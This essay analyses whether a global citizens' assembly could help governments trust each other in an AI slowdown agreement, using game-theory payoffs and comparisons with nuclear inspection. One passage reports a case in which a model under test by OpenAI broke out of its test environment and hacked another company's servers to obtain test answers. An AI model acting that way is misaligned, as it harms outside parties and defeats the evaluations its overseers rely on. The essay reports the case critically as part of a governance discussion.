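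A deal could also let each government choose between places on the panel for its citizens and a larger payment. Open societies could take the places and closed ones the money, so no government would have to accept a benefit it saw as a threat. But people in closed societies, whom the channel was meant to reach, would lose their say. The money might not fully satisfy their governments either. If the panel went ahead without their citizens, it would still write rules for AI models that those citizens might use, and a government that feared the models' answers would want to be paid for that too.

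## A citizens' assembly as a witness that others are keeping their promises

A government that holds back on AI while others secretly race ahead could lose badly, and the more it fears this, the more compensation it will want. If a citizens' assembly could assure the government that other countries were keeping their promises, the government might accept restraint for less compensation, even if it had no other use for the assembly.

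Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, proposed an independent global assembly for roughly this purpose in September 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

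Landemore and Tang doubt that such promises will end the race, because American companies and officials can always answer that China will win if they slow down. They describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. Ending the outer race would take away the companies' best excuse for the inner one. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, called for shared rules like those of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, instead of voluntary promises. But a government that accepts shared rules still has to believe that others are following them.

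### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will leave first. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country could gain by racing on.

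Suppose two governments are deciding whether to hold back on AI. If both do, each gets 4. A government that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that holds back alone gets 0. The expected payoff from holding back is therefore 4 times the probability that the other government also holds back, so a government should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will too.

If the government is 60% confident that the other side is keeping its promise, holding back is worth 2.4 on average. The government then needs compensation of 0.6, which it must receive whatever the other side does. If a trusted witness raised its confidence to 80%, holding back would be worth 3.2, and the government would need no compensation.

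Citizen participation could therefore reduce the compensation a government needs, even though it is not itself compensation. Most of the objection still holds, because the government could not trade the assembly's voice or use it to threaten anyone. But the government would have less need to do either.

It also wouldn't matter that everyone could read the assembly's reports. Reassurance is worth something only to a government that holds back, because one that races gets a payoff of 3 whatever the assembly reports. This differs from a seat on a panel, which Brazilians would have anyway.

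### How a witness could change a government's mind

An honest witness must be able to report bad news. If there is a 40% chance that the other side is cheating, a perfect witness will report cheating 40% of the time, and those reports will make the government less confident. But the witness can help if it reports while the government can still race. The government could hold back after a good report and get 4, or race after a bad one and get 3, for an average of 3.6.

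The sooner a government can detect a betrayal, the less confident it needs to be that the other side will keep its promise. If it discovers the betrayal early enough to get 1.5 instead of 0, it needs to be only 60% sure of the other side to hold back without compensation. However, Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A violation that went unnoticed for half a year could use up most of that lead, so an assembly that met twice a year would be poorly suited to detecting violations in time.

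A witness might also make cheating less likely. Beijing might be willing to hold back but expect Washington to race, because it knows that Washington distrusts it. A public report that reassured Washington could solve this, because each government would know that the other had read it. A secret intelligence report could not, because Beijing would not know about it. Tang made a looser version of this point in a July talk published by the speech archive SayIt (2026), calling common knowledge "the only way people from different cultures can work together."

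Assurance gets harder as the group grows. In Rousseau's parable, one deserter spoils the hunt for everyone. If that were true of twenty countries, each would have to be 75% sure that all nineteen others would hold back. If each of the nineteen had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all would do so would be 38%. In practice, cheating by a small country would do much less damage than cheating by the United States or China.

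### Governments that would rather win

All this assumes that nobody wants to race against a rival that has stopped. If a government would get 5 by racing alone, more than the 4 it gets from a shared slowdown, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better for it whatever the other side does. The table shows how much compensation the government would then need if it still gets 3 when both sides race.

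| Confidence that the other side will hold back | Needed if racing alone pays 3 | Needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | None | 1.4 |
| 100% | None | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a witness reduces the compensation a government needs for restraint, but never below 1. It could reduce it further if the agreement lasted long enough for the other side to respond to cheating. A cheat would get 5 only until the other side noticed and started racing again, after which both would get 3. If cheating went unnoticed for less than half the period, the cheat would average less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement. This would be a weaker deterrent if a short lead in AI could become permanent.

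Landemore and Tang deny that either race is a simple prisoner's dilemma, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump does not seem to agree. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". This sounds more like a wish to win than a fear of betrayal, though a president might talk this way before a negotiation whatever his motive.

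China was competing too. According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), Xi used a summit in New Delhi that same weekend to promote a China-led network of open-source AI for developing economies. The executive who had proposed pacing AI conceded that the United States and China might be unable to agree on a limit that each could verify. The two presidents agreed that month to set up a channel on AI safety, but it commits neither side to slowing down.

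American voters may see the race differently from their president. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls don't show what voters would want if China stopped and the United States could win. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals.

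Governments' preferences could also change with their view of the danger. Finke suggests that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A government that came to fear its own AI models as much as its rival's would gain less from racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back. Evidence about the danger might therefore have to come before an assembly could help, because until then governments would want to race even if the assembly assured them that their rivals were keeping their promises.

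### What inspectors can establish

Evaluators with an employee's access could see which models a company was training, how much computing power it was using and how the models performed in tests. If an agreement capped computing power, they could compare the company's use with the cap, and a citizens' assembly of a thousand people chosen by lottery would add nothing to that measurement.

But the promised access covers only the companies that offer it. An evaluator at OpenAI cannot see a secret government project or a data centre in China. Governments would need satellites, records of chip sales and informants to find those, and an assembly has none of these.

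Landemore and Tang complain that the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' findings cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. This is a good reason to want different inspectors, but they need not be ordinary citizens. An international agency could appoint them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Rivals could also inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A Chinese engineer who has been inside an American data centre is probably the person most likely to convince the Chinese government that its operators are following the rules.

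### What is left for citizens

Citizens are better suited to judging values and past conduct than to diagnosing technical incidents. Tang describes a case in which a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company's servers to get the answers. Specialists had to find out quickly how it did this, using details that could help other attackers and should not be shared with a thousand strangers.

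But OpenAI admitted in its own report that there had been earlier cheating, and Tang notes that the problem came to light this time only after an outside company had been harmed. After hearing from experts, as juries do, ordinary people can answer questions such as whether OpenAI should have disclosed the earlier cases and whether its explanation was honest.

An agreement on restraint would raise many questions of this kind. Finke notes that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because developers could still improve their training data and algorithms. A company might stay under the cap while its models improved as fast as before. Inspectors could report both facts, but someone would have to decide whether the company had kept a promise to slow down. Countries may also disagree about whether a party had a good reason to leave the agreement. According to Finke, the United Nations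 does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Citizens could also help decide in advance what should slow down. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants to keep accelerating safe uses such as translation and to give them the computing power meant for the least understood systems. Experts can estimate how risky a system is, but how much risk to accept is a question of values. An assembly could also agree on what officials may do in an emergency, such as shutting down a data centre, and later review whether they stayed within those limits.

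Finally, citizens could check the inspection itself without knowing how to train a model. They could ask whether inspectors got into every building they had asked to see, who paid them, and whether anyone had suppressed a dissenting report.

How much an assembly would reassure a government depends on what the government doubts. Suppose a government is 60% confident that others are keeping their promises, with 30 points of its doubt about hidden data centres and 10 about lenient inspectors. An assembly that removed every doubt about the inspectors would raise the government's confidence to 70% and cut the compensation it needs from 0.6 to 0.2.

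### Whether Beijing or Washington would believe it

An assembly that no government controls has no obvious reason to lie for any of them, but each government might suspect that its rival controls some of the members. If seats were proportional to population, China would have about four times as many members as the United States. American officials would wonder whether the Chinese members could safely accuse their own government of cheating.

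Beijing would have its own suspicions, because one of the people who proposed the assembly teaches at Yale and the other, Tang, represents Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. In July, Tang mentioned visiting 28 countries in about a year, all of them democracies. Chinese officials would probably want a different organiser, such as the United Nations, and a say in who briefs the members.

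Americans would have more reason to trust a finding that China was complying if most of the American members had voted for it than if it had passed because of the Chinese members' votes. The organisers could publish the votes by country to show which had happened, but members from authoritarian countries would then lose some of the protection of a secret ballot.

Neither government would rely on the assembly for facts its own spies could check. The assembly might still help by publicly confirming facts that a government knows but cannot publish without exposing its sources. If American intelligence found that China was complying, an assembly report that reached the same conclusion could help a president defend continued restraint to a sceptical Congress.

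A more powerful assembly might be harder for governments to accept. Finke warns that if a council of experts had the authority to relax an agreement, governments could see it as a limit on their sovereignty, because the council might weigh the risks differently than they would. Landemore and Tang's essay calls for the people to set the pace of frontier AI as well. A government that had lost an argument with the assembly about the pace might not trust it to judge the government's compliance.

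In the July talk, Tang compared relying on a single source of shared knowledge to building a tower of Babel, which attracts attacks and eventually falls. Tang preferred knowledge spread among many communities. By the same reasoning, several assemblies that examined the same evidence separately would be harder to capture than one global assembly. But they would take more organising, and Landemore herself doubts there is time for even one full global process.

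An assembly would probably be most useful to countries that cannot check for themselves. The United States and China have large intelligence services and could demand to inspect each other. Brazil has much less chance of learning what happens inside an American or Chinese data centre, so a credible public report could raise its confidence more. But the other parties could also reassure Brazil's government by giving it a place on the inspection team. The government would then see the evidence directly and have something to bargain with.
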